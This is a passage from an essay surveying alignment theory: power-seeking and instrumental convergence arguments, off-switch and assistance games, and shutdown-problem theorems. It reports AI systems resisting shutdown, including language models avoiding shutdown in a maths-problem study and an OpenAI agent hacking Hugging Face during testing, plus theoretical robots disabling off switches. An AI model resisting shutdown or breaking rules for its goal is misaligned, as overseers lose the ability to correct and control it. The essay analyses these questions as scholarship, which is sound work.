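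Gallow then considers what a rational superintelligence, which he calls Sia, would do if its desires were a random draw from all possible desires. He has doubts about this assumption, because training an AI for a task might well make it want to do that task, but he grants it for the sake of argument. On his definition of a random draw, we have no reason to expect Sia to prefer one possible world to another, and learning how much it likes one world doesn't help predict how much it likes the rest.

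In a single choice between two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, even if one is to seize a fortune and the other is to do nothing. When there are more options, or a series of choices, Gallow finds three biases.

One bias is towards actions that leave less to chance. Sia values an action with many possible results at the average of their values. Averaging evens out the extremes, so such an action is less likely to be the best or the worst option than an action with one certain result. The effect can be small. In one of Gallow's illustrations, Sia chooses the most predictable of three actions about 38% of the time and the least predictable about 29% of the time. Gallow sees no reason to think that gaining resources or intelligence makes the future more predictable for Sia, and suspects that it might make it less predictable.

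Sia is also biased towards keeping its current desires, at least in many simple decisions. Gallow considers this the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Southan, Ward and Semler reject it in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, arguing that an agent that abandons its goal is not failing to take the means to a goal it has. They may be right that abandoning a goal is not irrational, but an agent that plans ahead would still have Häggström's reason to keep its goal, which is that changing it would lead to fewer paperclips.

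The remaining bias is towards actions that allow more choices later, as in the toy example above. Sia compares A with the best of B, C and D, and chooses A only a quarter of the time. So Gallow and Turner's team agree that an agent with unknown goals will tend to keep its options open, but they disagree about whether people should find this alarming.

Gallow gives two reasons to doubt that it is. A world without people might offer Sia fewer choices, since dealing with other agents forces many decisions. And having more possible choices is different from staying alive. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible choices, so a random Sia is likely to play. Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". If you ask people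 to pick a number up to a billion, they are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't pick either.

Gallow's model also has a weakness. If Sia's desires about different worlds are unrelated, it might love a world with a billion paperclips and hate one with a billion and one. The goals that worry Bostrom follow a pattern. For example, an agent that wants paperclips likes nearly every world with a lot of them. Resources are useful for goals of this kind, so a model in which such goals almost never occur was unlikely to show a bias towards resources.

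### Tarsney's partial defence

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Tarsney (2025) defends what he calls an element of truth in the thesis. He thinks the existing theorems assume too much. They require an agent that adds up discounted rewards over time, and they make substantial assumptions about the decisions it faces. His model uses decision trees, which consist of choices, chance events and final outcomes. Each strategy an agent could follow results in a lottery, which assigns a probability to every outcome. An agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

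Tarsney also considers an agent with random goals, but he does not assume that its attitudes to different outcomes are unrelated. He requires only that no outcome has an advantage over another from the start, that no pattern of preferences is impossible, and that the agent is not indifferent to everything. He then works out how often such an agent would choose the more powerful of two positions, for four definitions of "more powerful":

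| What the more powerful position offers | How likely a random agent is to choose it |
|---|---|
| Every lottery that the other position offers, and some others | More likely than not |
| The same, with room to shift the odds in every direction | Certain |
| A relabelled copy of the other position's lotteries, and some others | At least as likely as not |
| A relabelled copy, with room to shift the odds in every direction | More likely than not |

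Tarsney uses the definition in the first row to argue that survival is a convergent goal. A dead agent can do nothing, and a living agent could produce the same lottery by choosing to do nothing, so survival never reduces its options. He admits that this is somewhat idealized. An agent that cared about whether it existed, for example, would regard being dead and being alive but doing nothing as different outcomes.

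Positions in real life rarely stand in any of these relations, because most choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One position lets an agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that hates one outcome and is happy with the other nine prefers the first position, because it can rule that outcome out. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 25% chance of getting that outcome instead of 11%. Nobody can predict which position an agent would choose without knowing which of these two kinds it is.

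The problem disappears if an agent could get absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. For any agent that maximises expected utility, no position is better than absolute power, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. Such an agent would have reason to seek it unless the agent already expected to do very well or the attempt had very large downsides. Instrumental convergence therefore supports much stronger predictions about an AI that could take over the world than about one of many AIs with similar abilities. This matches Bostrom's focus on a superintelligence without rivals, and it makes the argument depend on whether any system could get that far ahead.

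Tarsney also notes that one agent's power does not always reduce another's. If a group of friends orders a pizza and all would agree to anything, each has absolute power over the toppings. The example doesn't cover agents that want different things and refuse to defer to each other, and he leaves to future work the question of when seeking power means taking it from someone else. In reply to Gallow's point about "more likely" and "likely", he says that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent AI would seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

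### The Dreamland problem

Tarsney was partly replying to Thorstad, who had criticised the theorems in a working paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Thorstad's 2026 paper develops three objections to Turner and colleagues but does not discuss Tarsney's model.

Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown is not the same as disempowering humanity. He takes the theorems to show at most that an AI already trying to disempower people would resist being switched off. This is somewhat unfair, because the theorems cover agents with any reward function, including ones with no interest in people. But Thorstad is right that the theorems do not show how far an agent would go to stay switched on. He adds that seeking power in Turner's sense is compatible with almost any aim, including saving the whales.

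In his most original objection, a thought experiment, designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave, and it does only harmless things there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere. By the same theorem, entering Dreamland is then optimal for most reward functions.

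In the toy example, the designers can reverse the result merely by describing being switched off in more detail, replacing A with nine dream states and leaving B, C and D as they are. The best of the twelve end states is then in Dreamland in nine twelfths of the orders, so the agent goes left three quarters of the time. Before the change, it went right three quarters of the time.

Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues two options. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, in which case designers have an easy way to make AI safe. Or they can say that an intelligent agent would see that all the dream states are much the same and treat them as one. He finds the second option more plausible, but it means that counting states is a poor way to predict what an agent will do.

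A defender could reply that a paperclip maximiser would ignore Dreamland, however many states it has, because it contains no paperclips. This is a good reason to expect a paperclip maximiser to avoid being switched off. But it relies on an assumption about what the agent wants, and the theorem was meant to hold for most reward functions without one. Dreamland is therefore a stronger objection to the proof than to Bostrom's original argument, which starts with agents that have goals in the outside world.

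Thorstad's remaining objection is that we can learn little about an AI by counting reshuffled reward functions unless training is about equally likely to produce any of them. Suppose that he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a person who enjoys robbing old ladies, but it does not follow that Thorstad could easily have been that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more reshufflings that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit it.

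Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this. They acknowledge that some reshufflings may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They respond that it may still be hard to find one that does not reward harmful power-seeking. This claim about the difficulty of alignment may well be true, but they do not prove it.

### From optimal policies to trained systems

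Putting the thesis into mathematics helped it reach machine learning researchers. The NeurIPS paper proved something new about a model the field already used, and a conference referee could check the proof without deciding whether AI is dangerous. But mathematics alone does not explain where these papers appeared, since a philosophy journal published Gallow's article, which also contains proofs. We also can't conclude from the NeurIPS paper that Bostrom or Russell persuaded sceptics in the field, since Russell's centre, CHAI, supported three of its five authors.

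The exact assumptions also made the argument easier to criticise. Thorstad could construct Dreamland only because Turner and colleagues had defined exactly what counts as a state and as "most". Bostrom's phrase "wide range of final goals" is much harder to criticise in this way because it is less precise.

However, the theorems describe optimal policies, and nobody trains an AI system to be optimal at anything complicated. Turner and Tadepalli addressed this gap a year later in a second NeurIPS paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They dropped the assumptions that the agent behaves optimally and can observe everything, and considered decision-makers ranging from optimal to random, including ones that learn from experience. The important property is that someone can redirect the decision-maker towards different outcomes by changing a setting, such as its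 reward function.

The toy example shows why optimality matters less than it seems. Suppose the agent accepts any end state worth at least 3 and picks one of the two acceptable states at random. Across all 24 orders, it still goes right three quarters of the time, because it chooses each end state equally often and three of the four are on the right.

This answers the complaint that real systems are not optimal, but not Thorstad's complaint about reshuffling, because the result still counts possible settings whether or not developers are likely to produce them. In a 2023 preprint, *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar consider training and argue that power-seeking can be likely in trained systems and can help people predict what those systems will do. Thorstad lists the preprint among the work that builds on Turner's model and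 thinks many of his criticisms should apply to that work too. Tarsney includes the preprint in his complaint about restrictive assumptions.

Turner himself came to seriously doubt the approach. In a September 2021 interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2021), he already called maximising an objective an "unnatural or improper frame" for producing the kind of AI people want, and cited the power-seeking paper as a reason. At that stage he could still treat the theorems as a warning against building agents that maximise an objective. Later he agreed with a critic who had told him that it was misguided to think about optimal policies at all. He said that ignoring this advice was a serious error that had made his work much less useful.

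Turner now thinks the first paper encourages people to confuse the reward used in training with the goal of the trained system. Developers use reward to adjust how a system behaves, and the trained system may not pursue reward at all. If so, a theorem about what most reward functions make optimal does not show what goals a trained system will have. He still finds the theorems interesting as results about agents that choose by comparing outcomes, and he considers the second paper better for explaining the danger to machine learning researchers. But he was reluctant to publicise even that one, because he worried it would reinforce a misleading picture of AI systems as maximisers.

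## Russell's argument in Human Compatible and the papers behind it

Turner's theorems are about agents that maximise a fixed reward. In *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell argues that researchers should stop designing AI systems this way and instead build machines that are uncertain about what people want. Russell and three colleagues had already worked out the central idea mathematically in two conference papers.

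### The standard model

Russell's target is what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. A route planner minimises travel time, for example, and a reinforcement learning system maximises its reward. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) points out that control theory, statistics and economics work in much the same way. His argument that this is dangerous has three premises and a conclusion:

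1. AI researchers build machines to pursue a fixed objective that people supply.
2. Outside artificial settings such as board games, people can hardly ever state their objectives completely and correctly.
3. The more capable a machine is, the more effectively it will pursue the objective it has, including by stopping people from interfering.
4. So if researchers keep building machines this way, sufficiently capable ones will cause outcomes that people do not want and cannot correct.

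Surveys have since put a version of this argument to AI researchers.

Russell's textbook illustrates the second premise with a robot vacuum cleaner. If the robot gets a reward for cleaning up dirt, its best policy is to keep dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again.

The third premise explains why a small mistake can become a large one. Suppose people tell a machine to make as much of something as it can, and forget to mention a side effect that gets worse as output grows. They value each unit at 1, but the side effect does x²/20 worth of harm, so x units have a net value of x − x²/20. With this same flawed objective, a machine that can make only 2 units does a net good of 1.8, and the omission hardly matters. A machine that can make 10 does a net good of 5, which is the best possible result, but one that can make 40 does a net harm of 40. The example assumes that the harm grows faster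 than the benefit, which is not true of every mistake.

People could switch off the third machine if it didn't prevent them. Russell's best-known line on this is that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead, which applies Bostrom's point about self-preservation to a household robot.

Melanie Mitchell's essay against the book rejects the third premise. She thinks a machine with general intelligence would also have common sense and values, which would restrain it. In a review for *Nature*, the ethicist David Leslie similarly struggled to see any intelligence in Russell's example of a robot that suffocates humanity to make the oceans less acidic. This objection is close to Müller and Cannon's objection to Bostrom, and MIRI's distinction between knowing and caring is again a possible reply.

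### The three principles

Russell proposes three principles for designing better machines. They are guidance for developers, not rules for programmers to write into the machine.

1. "The machine's only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences." Preferences here include everything a person might care about, however far in the future. The machine has no goals of its own, not even survival.
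2. "The machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are." Russell wants it to give some probability, perhaps a tiny one, to every preference that is logically possible. Otherwise no amount of evidence could lead it to the preferences it had ruled out.
3. "The ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behavior." Behaviour includes any choice between options, such as a decision to switch the machine off.

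The principles assume that people have preferences stable enough for a machine to estimate, which *The Specification Trap* (2025) disputes.

### Assistance games

The mathematical version of this proposal is the assistance game. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), co-written by Russell, introduced it at NeurIPS. The paper starts from inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique in which a machine watches someone's behaviour and infers what reward they are pursuing. This technique has two flaws as a way to align a machine. A robot that adopts the reward it infers will want coffee for itself after watching someone make coffee in the morning. The technique also assumes the person does the task as efficiently as possible, whereas a good teacher slows down, explains things and shows what to do if something goes wrong.

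In an assistance game, a person and a robot act in the same environment. A parameter θ describes what the person wants. The person knows θ, and the robot knows only how probable each value of θ is. At each step they both see the state of the world, s, and choose actions, a<sup>H</sup> and a<sup>R</sup>. Both then receive the same reward:

R(s, a<sup>H</sup>, a<sup>R</sup>; θ)

The robot therefore does well only if the person gets what they want, so the robot has a reason to learn what that is and the person has a reason to teach it.

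Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which a person makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot watches, and then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ to the person and each staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person likes staples slightly more. Someone who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But the robot would then conclude that the person probably likes staples much more, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on their own items but gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the best joint strategy, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

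The paper also proves that these games reduce to a problem with a single decision-maker, which makes them easier to solve. Games in which two cooperating players have different private information are usually extraordinarily hard for a computer, but here the only private information is θ, so the robot needs to track only the current state and its beliefs about θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that even the reduced problem may be very difficult, and that the reduction assumes someone can program the person as well as the robot.

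They then ran simulations on a grid with 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences. The robot did better after demonstrations designed to teach it than after demonstrations that simply earned the most reward. A program simulated the person, so the results show that the method works as intended but not that real people would teach this way.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), by the same four researchers, applies the idea to shutdown. It describes a robot that is considering an action and has three choices. The robot can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the person, but it does not know how good the action would be. The researchers presented the paper in 2017 at IJCAI, a general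 AI conference.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person always judges correctly, they will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so waiting for their decision is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. This is more than either alternative, so the robot should leave its off switch alone.

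Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in general, when the person is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The person's decision gives the robot information about whether the action is good. A bolt of lightning that disabled the robot half the time would give it no such information, and in this example waiting for the lightning would be worth only 1.

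Real people make mistakes, so suppose the person misjudges the action with probability e, whether it is good or bad. They then stop a good action with probability 0.6e and allow a bad one with probability 0.4e. Each mistake lowers the payoff by 10, so waiting is worth 6 − 10e. Acting at once is still worth 2, so waiting stops being the better choice at e = 0.4.

A more confident robot is much less tolerant of mistakes:

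| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Error rate at which waiting stops being better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

With these payoffs, the limit is the probability that the action is bad. The robot waits only if the person is less likely than the robot to be wrong about the action.

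The paper uses a more forgiving model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If an action is worth U, the person allows it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means the person is less reliable. With β = 5, someone would misjudge an action worth 10 or −10 about 12% of the time, and one worth 1 or −1 about 45% of the time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of human error and describes the original assumptions about errors and beliefs as typically unrealistic.

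However, the robot should not always wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool to give the toddler an off switch. Designers also cannot solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence justifies will choose worse actions. The loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from.

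### What the AI referees could check

Russell presented different parts of his case to different readers. The NeurIPS and IJCAI referees received definitions, theorems and, in the NeurIPS paper, simulations. They could check these, like Turner's theorems, without having any opinion about superintelligence. Both papers also mention the larger worry. The NeurIPS paper opens with Wiener's warning and cites Bostrom's book, and the IJCAI paper quotes Alan Turing's 1951 suggestion that people might turn off the power "at strategic moments".

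Russell used a trade book to make the general argument that AI threatens humanity because of the standard model. The theorems in the papers support the claim that AI researchers could study this problem with their own tools, but they do not directly support the general argument, because a solution can work in a mathematical model even if the problem is rare in practice. The technical work probably made Russell's book easier for AI researchers to take seriously than a warning without such work behind it, although the papers' acceptance does not show that any referee found his argument convincing.

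### Errors that the machine does not suspect

The off-switch theorem assumes that the robot's uncertainty covers the mistakes its designers might have made. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey 2017) shows what can happen if it does not. In one example, a robot chooses between a safe plan, worth 1, and a risky plan, which is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 depending on the person's preferences. The robot does not know which, but would normally learn from the person's instructions. In 10% of cases, however, a programmer has made a sign error, so the robot calculates the risky plan's value as +54 instead of −50.

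The faulty robot thinks the risky plan is worth either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so nothing the person tells it about their preferences can change its choice. It also ignores an instruction to shut down. In 5% of cases the robot is faulty and the risky plan is terrible. These cases lower the person's expected value by 2.5, and the other 95% can raise it by at most 1.9, so the person expects to lose whatever instructions they give.

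Carey then considers a robot that programmers have hard-wired to obey the shutdown command. The person can order the safe plan and shut the robot down if it disobeys, a strategy worth 0.9 on average. This works until the faulty robot finds a way to avoid the situation where the button is effective.

Russell's second principle partly addresses this problem, because a robot that gave some probability to every possible preference would not be certain that the risky plan was good. Carey replies that no computer could reason about every possible preference and world, so designers will have to use shortcuts, which may also contain errors. He regards the theorems as "no substitute for a working shutdown button", because people need the button most when the designers have got something else wrong. But he thinks it quite feasible to add a small shutdown module with rigorously verified code to an assistance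 game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already listed wrong models as a subject for future work.

### Confidence and misleading signals

Another objection is that the robot's reason to defer disappears as it learns. In the table above, waiting for a perfect judge gains 4 when the robot is 60% confident, but only 0.1 when it is 99% confident. Russell replies that the machine "will never achieve complete certainty" (quoted in *On Controllability of AI*, 2020).

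This reply is enough only if the person never makes mistakes. A robot that is 99% confident is not certain, but it would still overrule someone who is wrong 2% of the time. The person must also be able to resolve the robot's remaining uncertainty, because a robot that could learn nothing more from them might as well act on its best guess. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention the related problem that the off switch is the only source of information in their model. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it can elsewhere, and then decide for itself.

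In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), the philosopher Sven Neth develops the objection using an example from Russell's book. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. Rob thinks the value to Alice could be anything from −40 to 60, all equally likely. Booking is worth 10 on average. Asking first is worth 18, because there is a 60% chance that Alice will agree, and the booking is then worth 30 on average. Neth changes the range to between −10 and 90, which makes booking worth 40 and asking worth 40.5. If the answer Rob hears is wrong about Alice's preferences more than about 1.2% of the time, because Rob mishears her or because she is fooling herself, Rob does better by booking without asking.

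Neth agrees that Rob is right to ignore Alice if she is probably mistaken, provided that Rob's initial beliefs are reasonable. But Russell wanted machines to defer because nobody knows how to write down the right objective, and writing down the right initial beliefs about people's preferences is presumably just as hard. If so, the off-switch game replaces one hard specification problem with another. This is probably the most damaging objection to the claim that such machines are "provably beneficial", because it requires only ordinary human error.

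Even a very confident robot can have a good reason to ask before acting, as long as it recognises that the action might be catastrophic. Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.999 and −1,000 with probability 0.001. Acting at once has an expected value of 8.99. Waiting for a person to decide has an expected value of 9.99 − 10.99e, where e is the probability that the person is wrong, so the robot should wait unless e is more than about 9%. If the bad outcome were only −10, the limit would be 0.1%.

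Neth also questions whether real machines would fit the model. The theorem assumes that the robot updates its beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, but exact updating is computationally intractable in general. A robot that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer not to learn something because the evidence could mislead it. Neth concludes that a proof that an AI is beneficial must rest either on strong assumptions that may not be true of real systems or on weak assumptions that do not prove much.

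*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), from Russell's centre, finds that a machine assisting a perfectly rational person will sometimes avoid shutdown if the two have different information. If the machine has seen evidence that an action is good but cannot share that evidence, it may expect the person to stop the action by mistake.

### Whose preferences count

The basic assistance game involves one person. Russell accepts that machines will have to mediate between people whose preferences conflict, and that philosophers and social scientists have struggled with this problem for millennia. He lists several open questions, including what to do about people who want others to suffer and how to compare one person's preferences with another's.

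The problem also affects the off switch. Suppose Ann controls the switch, and an action is worth +10 to her and −12 to Ben. She will allow it, although it does more harm than good overall. A machine that adds up everyone's preferences would have a reason to overrule her. The theorem guarantees deference only to someone whose choices reflect everything the machine is trying to achieve.

### Thornley's theorems on the shutdown problem

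A different line of research asks how to keep a machine under control even if it does not care what people want. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, published in *Philosophical Studies*, defines the problem as designing an agent that:

1. shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button,
2. does not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, and
3. otherwise pursues its goals competently.

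Researchers at MIRI and a colleague had posed a version of the problem in 2015. Thornley proves three theorems about why it is difficult.

The first theorem shows that if an agent prefers what happens when the button stays unpressed, it will try to prevent the pressing, and if it has the opposite preference, it will try to cause it. The proof needs six conditions. Most are standard requirements of consistent choice, but one is that the agent cares only about the results, not about whether it has interfered with the button.

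The second theorem suggests that useful agents will usually have such a preference. For example, an agent whose job is to discover facts might have a short life or a long one and discover between 0 and 5 facts in either, which gives 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer in lives of the same length. If its preferences are also transitive and complete, it can be indifferent in at most 6 of the 36 pairs, because being indifferent between a short life and two different long lives would make it indifferent between the long lives too. It therefore prefers one life to the other in at least 30 pairs.

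The third theorem is about patience. A useful agent should be willing to give up 50 facts now for 101 facts later. Thornley shows that such an agent would also give up the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from getting the 101. More patient agents are more useful, but they will also give up more to control the button.

Thornley thinks that training the agent to dislike interfering with the button can be only part of a solution. An agent trained not to block the button might still hide its behaviour, mislead people or make a decoy button. The dislike might also be too weak to outweigh an unusually good opportunity.

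These results do not contradict Russell's. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models the shutdown problem as a special case of an assistance game. In Russell's version, a robot accepts shutdown because the person's decision changes its view of what is best. Thornley, like Carey, wants the button to work even if the robot has the wrong goals. Russell's approach is attractive if developers can make a machine care about people's preferences, but offers little protection if they fail.

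### Thorstad's reply

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, uses Russell's idea against Thornley. Thornley's first theorem compares an agent's prospects with and without shutdown, but the agent in the theorem hasn't been asked to shut down. A request can change what an agent prefers. When Thorstad's dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, the dog would rather eat it than not, but drops it when told to. Similarly, if people urgently ask an AI to shut down, it should take this as evidence that carrying on could be disastrous. An agent that cares about people's wishes would also distinguish ignoring a request from interfering with a shutdown button when nobody has asked for anything.

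Thorstad grants that it may be hard to build an AI that always does what people want. But he thinks an AI that sometimes fails to do what they want is very different from one that causes an existential catastrophe after people have begged it to stop.

The calculation with a loss of 1,000 supports Thorstad, since a small chance of disaster can be enough to make a machine consider human input. But Carey's faulty robot also considers human input, and its mistake prevents that input from changing its decision. Thorstad's reply therefore works for an AI whose values are roughly right with a few flaws, but not for one whose values are badly wrong. He fairly says that people who expect AI to have badly wrong values need to argue for it, but someone relying on the off switch as a last resort might reasonably want it to work in both cases.

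Thorstad discusses some evidence from real systems. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. Thorstad concludes that much of the resistance came from unclear instructions. The tasks were also harmless, so the results are weak evidence either way about a system with a strong reason to resist.

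Thorstad also argues that solutions to the shutdown problem can make AI systems less useful. Thornley and colleagues have tried training agents to prefer one life to another only when both are the same length. Such an agent may prefer five facts to four in a short life, but it has no preference between a short life and a long one, so it has no reason to give anything up to make its life longer. The second theorem doesn't apply to this agent because its preferences are incomplete.

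In one of Thorstad's examples, an agent collects coins on a grid and shuts down after two moves unless it presses a button that gives it three more. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects more coins. An agent trained in the new way presses it only about half the time, however many coins the extra moves would bring. Thorstad considers this a large loss to accept for preventing a danger that may be unlikely. But the loss is hard to separate from the benefit, because an agent that always delayed its shutdown to collect more coins would also have a reason to stop people from shutting it down.

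## Gabriel on what an AI should be aligned with

Russell wants machines to satisfy human preferences. In the 2020 paper in *Minds and Machines*, Gabriel argues that preferences are only one of several things designers could align an AI with, and a poor choice on their own. The paper makes three claims:

1. The technical and normative parts of alignment depend on each other.
2. Instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values are different targets, and an AI that follows one can violate another.
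3. The main task for theorists is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair, and not to discover the true morality.

Gabriel worked at DeepMind, an AI laboratory, which also published his summary of the article (Google DeepMind, 2020). The company's engineers could therefore have come across the argument through a colleague or the company website rather than in a philosophy journal.

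### Why the choice of values can't wait

Gabriel argues against what the paper calls the "simple thesis", that engineers can first work out how to load values into an AI and choose the values later. A training method may suit some moral theories better than others. Reinforcement learning maximises a total, and so does act utilitarianism, which holds that the right action is the one that produces the most happiness. A right, however, can rule out an action even when the action would increase the total. Suppose an action benefits five people by 3 each and harms one person by 10. The total is +5, so a maximiser takes the action, even if the one person has a right not to suffer that harm. A designer could add a penalty of 20 for violating the right, but the agent would still violate it if the action benefited eleven people by 3 each.

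Part of this section is now dated. Gabriel thought that theories that require an agent to weigh reasons, such as Kant's, were well beyond most AI systems. Language models can now discuss reasons at length, and companies write rules for them in ordinary prose. But a written rule does not guarantee that a model will follow it. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* (2026) describes an OpenAI agent's hack of Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, during testing as a case of a model breaking rules in pursuit of its assigned goal. Gabriel's argument would lead us to expect this kind of failure, though one incident can't show that the training method caused it.

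The technical work also depends on choices about values. Engineers who let an AI learn values from people still have to decide whether it should learn from everyone or leave out people who are cruel. If they want it to imitate a moral expert, they have to decide who that is. Gabriel adds that studying what people do cannot settle what they ought to do, because people could be mistaken.

### One bet and six targets

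Suppose Maya owes £2,000 on a credit card, at a high rate of interest, and £200 to her brother, whom she has promised to repay today. She has £200 in a betting account and her rent money in the bank, and her AI assistant can use both. She types "put everything on Comet in the 3:30", meaning the £200. Gabriel's six targets lead the assistant to do quite different things:

| Target | What the AI does | What happens to Maya's request |
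|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What she literally tells it to do | It bets the £200 and the rent |
| Expressed intentions | What she means | It bets the £200 |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour suggests she prefers | She usually bets again after a loss, so if Comet loses it places another bet for her |
| Informed, or ideal, preferences | What she would want if she were rational and informed | It bets only if she would still want to after learning the odds |
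| Interests | What is objectively good for her | It refuses and pays £200 off the credit card |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines this | It depends on the principles, but one about keeping promises would have it repay her brother |

Gabriel notes that technical researchers already largely agreed that an AI should not follow instructions too literally. Many of them wanted it to follow people's intentions instead. He thinks this is an improvement but not enough, because people can intend foolish or cruel things, and because a very fast system will have to make some decisions before anyone has formed an intention about them.

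Revealed preferences have the advantage that a machine can observe behaviour. Gabriel cites the first paper on assistance games as an example of this approach, although Russell treats behaviour as evidence about preferences, not as the preferences themselves. But many different goals fit the same behaviour. Maya's betting record could belong to someone who loves racing, someone who wrongly believes she is due a win, or an addict. Her record also says little about situations she has rarely faced, such as emergencies. Preferences may be a bad guide even when the machine knows them accurately, since some people want to harm themselves or to control what others do in private. People who have been poor for a long time may have learned to want very little, so an AI that satisfied their preferences would help to keep them poor.

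Informed preferences remove some of these mistakes. If the bookmaker offers 4 to 1 on Comet and the horse's real chance is 15%, a £200 bet returns £1,000 with probability 0.15, or £150 on average. Maya would probably not bet if she knew this and only wanted to pay her debts. But she might know it and still want the excitement. Hume held that good reasoning is compatible with any goal. Bostrom applied this view to machines, and Gabriel applies it to people. Some philosophers reply that a truly rational person would not pursue a worthless goal, but they disagree about which goals are worthless, so Gabriel looks for a less disputed target.

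People disagree less about interests, which include health, security, education and friendship. An AI that served Maya's interests would not help her ruin herself. But something can be in a person's interest without that person being entitled to it, as in Gabriel's example of stealing. Paying the credit card first is better for Maya financially, but it breaks her promise to her brother. Appealing to interests also doesn't settle how to weigh one person's interests against another's, or whether animals and future generations count.

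Gabriel therefore prefers to align AI with values, which in practice means people's beliefs about value. This avoids having to settle whether objective moral facts exist. It also lets designers combine the other targets, for example by letting people direct an AI as they like within certain limits. One such limit is John Stuart Mill's principle that people should be free to act as they wish unless they harm someone else. Applying it to Maya's case requires deciding whether paying her brother late counts as harming him. Gabriel accepts that the main difficulties remain in deciding which principles to use and who gets to choose them.

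### Fair principles instead of the true morality

One might expect a philosopher to answer by looking for the correct moral theory. Gabriel argues against this:

1. No moral theory that we have now is likely to capture the whole truth about morality.
2. Even if somebody found the truth, evidence and reason would not persuade everyone of it, because reasonable people hold different beliefs about value.
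3. Designing AI around a single moral doctrine would therefore impose it on people who reject it, and with a powerful technology this could become a form of domination.
4. So theorists should look for principles that people can accept while keeping their different beliefs.

The second premise comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, who applied it to states. It seems at least as plausible for AI systems that people use all over the world. The argument is weaker where it assumes that people are free and equal, because this is itself a moral belief that not everyone holds. Gabriel's approach would still impose some values, though fewer than a complete moral theory would.

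Fair agreement can also produce bad principles. Gabriel points out that past societies accepted serious injustices and concludes that tying AI too closely to present morality would be a mistake. Davis was more worried about tying it too loosely, and preferred even the morality of 1700 to an AI's own.

Gabriel describes three routes to fair principles, which designers could combine.

**An overlapping consensus on human rights.** People in an overlapping consensus accept the same principles for different reasons. One person may support human rights because life is sacred, and another because rights reduce suffering. Gabriel cites justifications of human rights from African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. The main difficulty is that the rights with the most support give the least guidance. Nearly everyone agrees that people have a right not to be attacked, but this doesn't help Maya's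 assistant. Rights to housing or health care would give designers more guidance, but fewer people accept them.

Gabriel also considers looking for consensus in existing codes of AI ethics. A 2019 review of 84 such documents found that they converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but differed on what these words meant. Companies produced the largest share, and people in Africa and South and Central America had little part in writing them.

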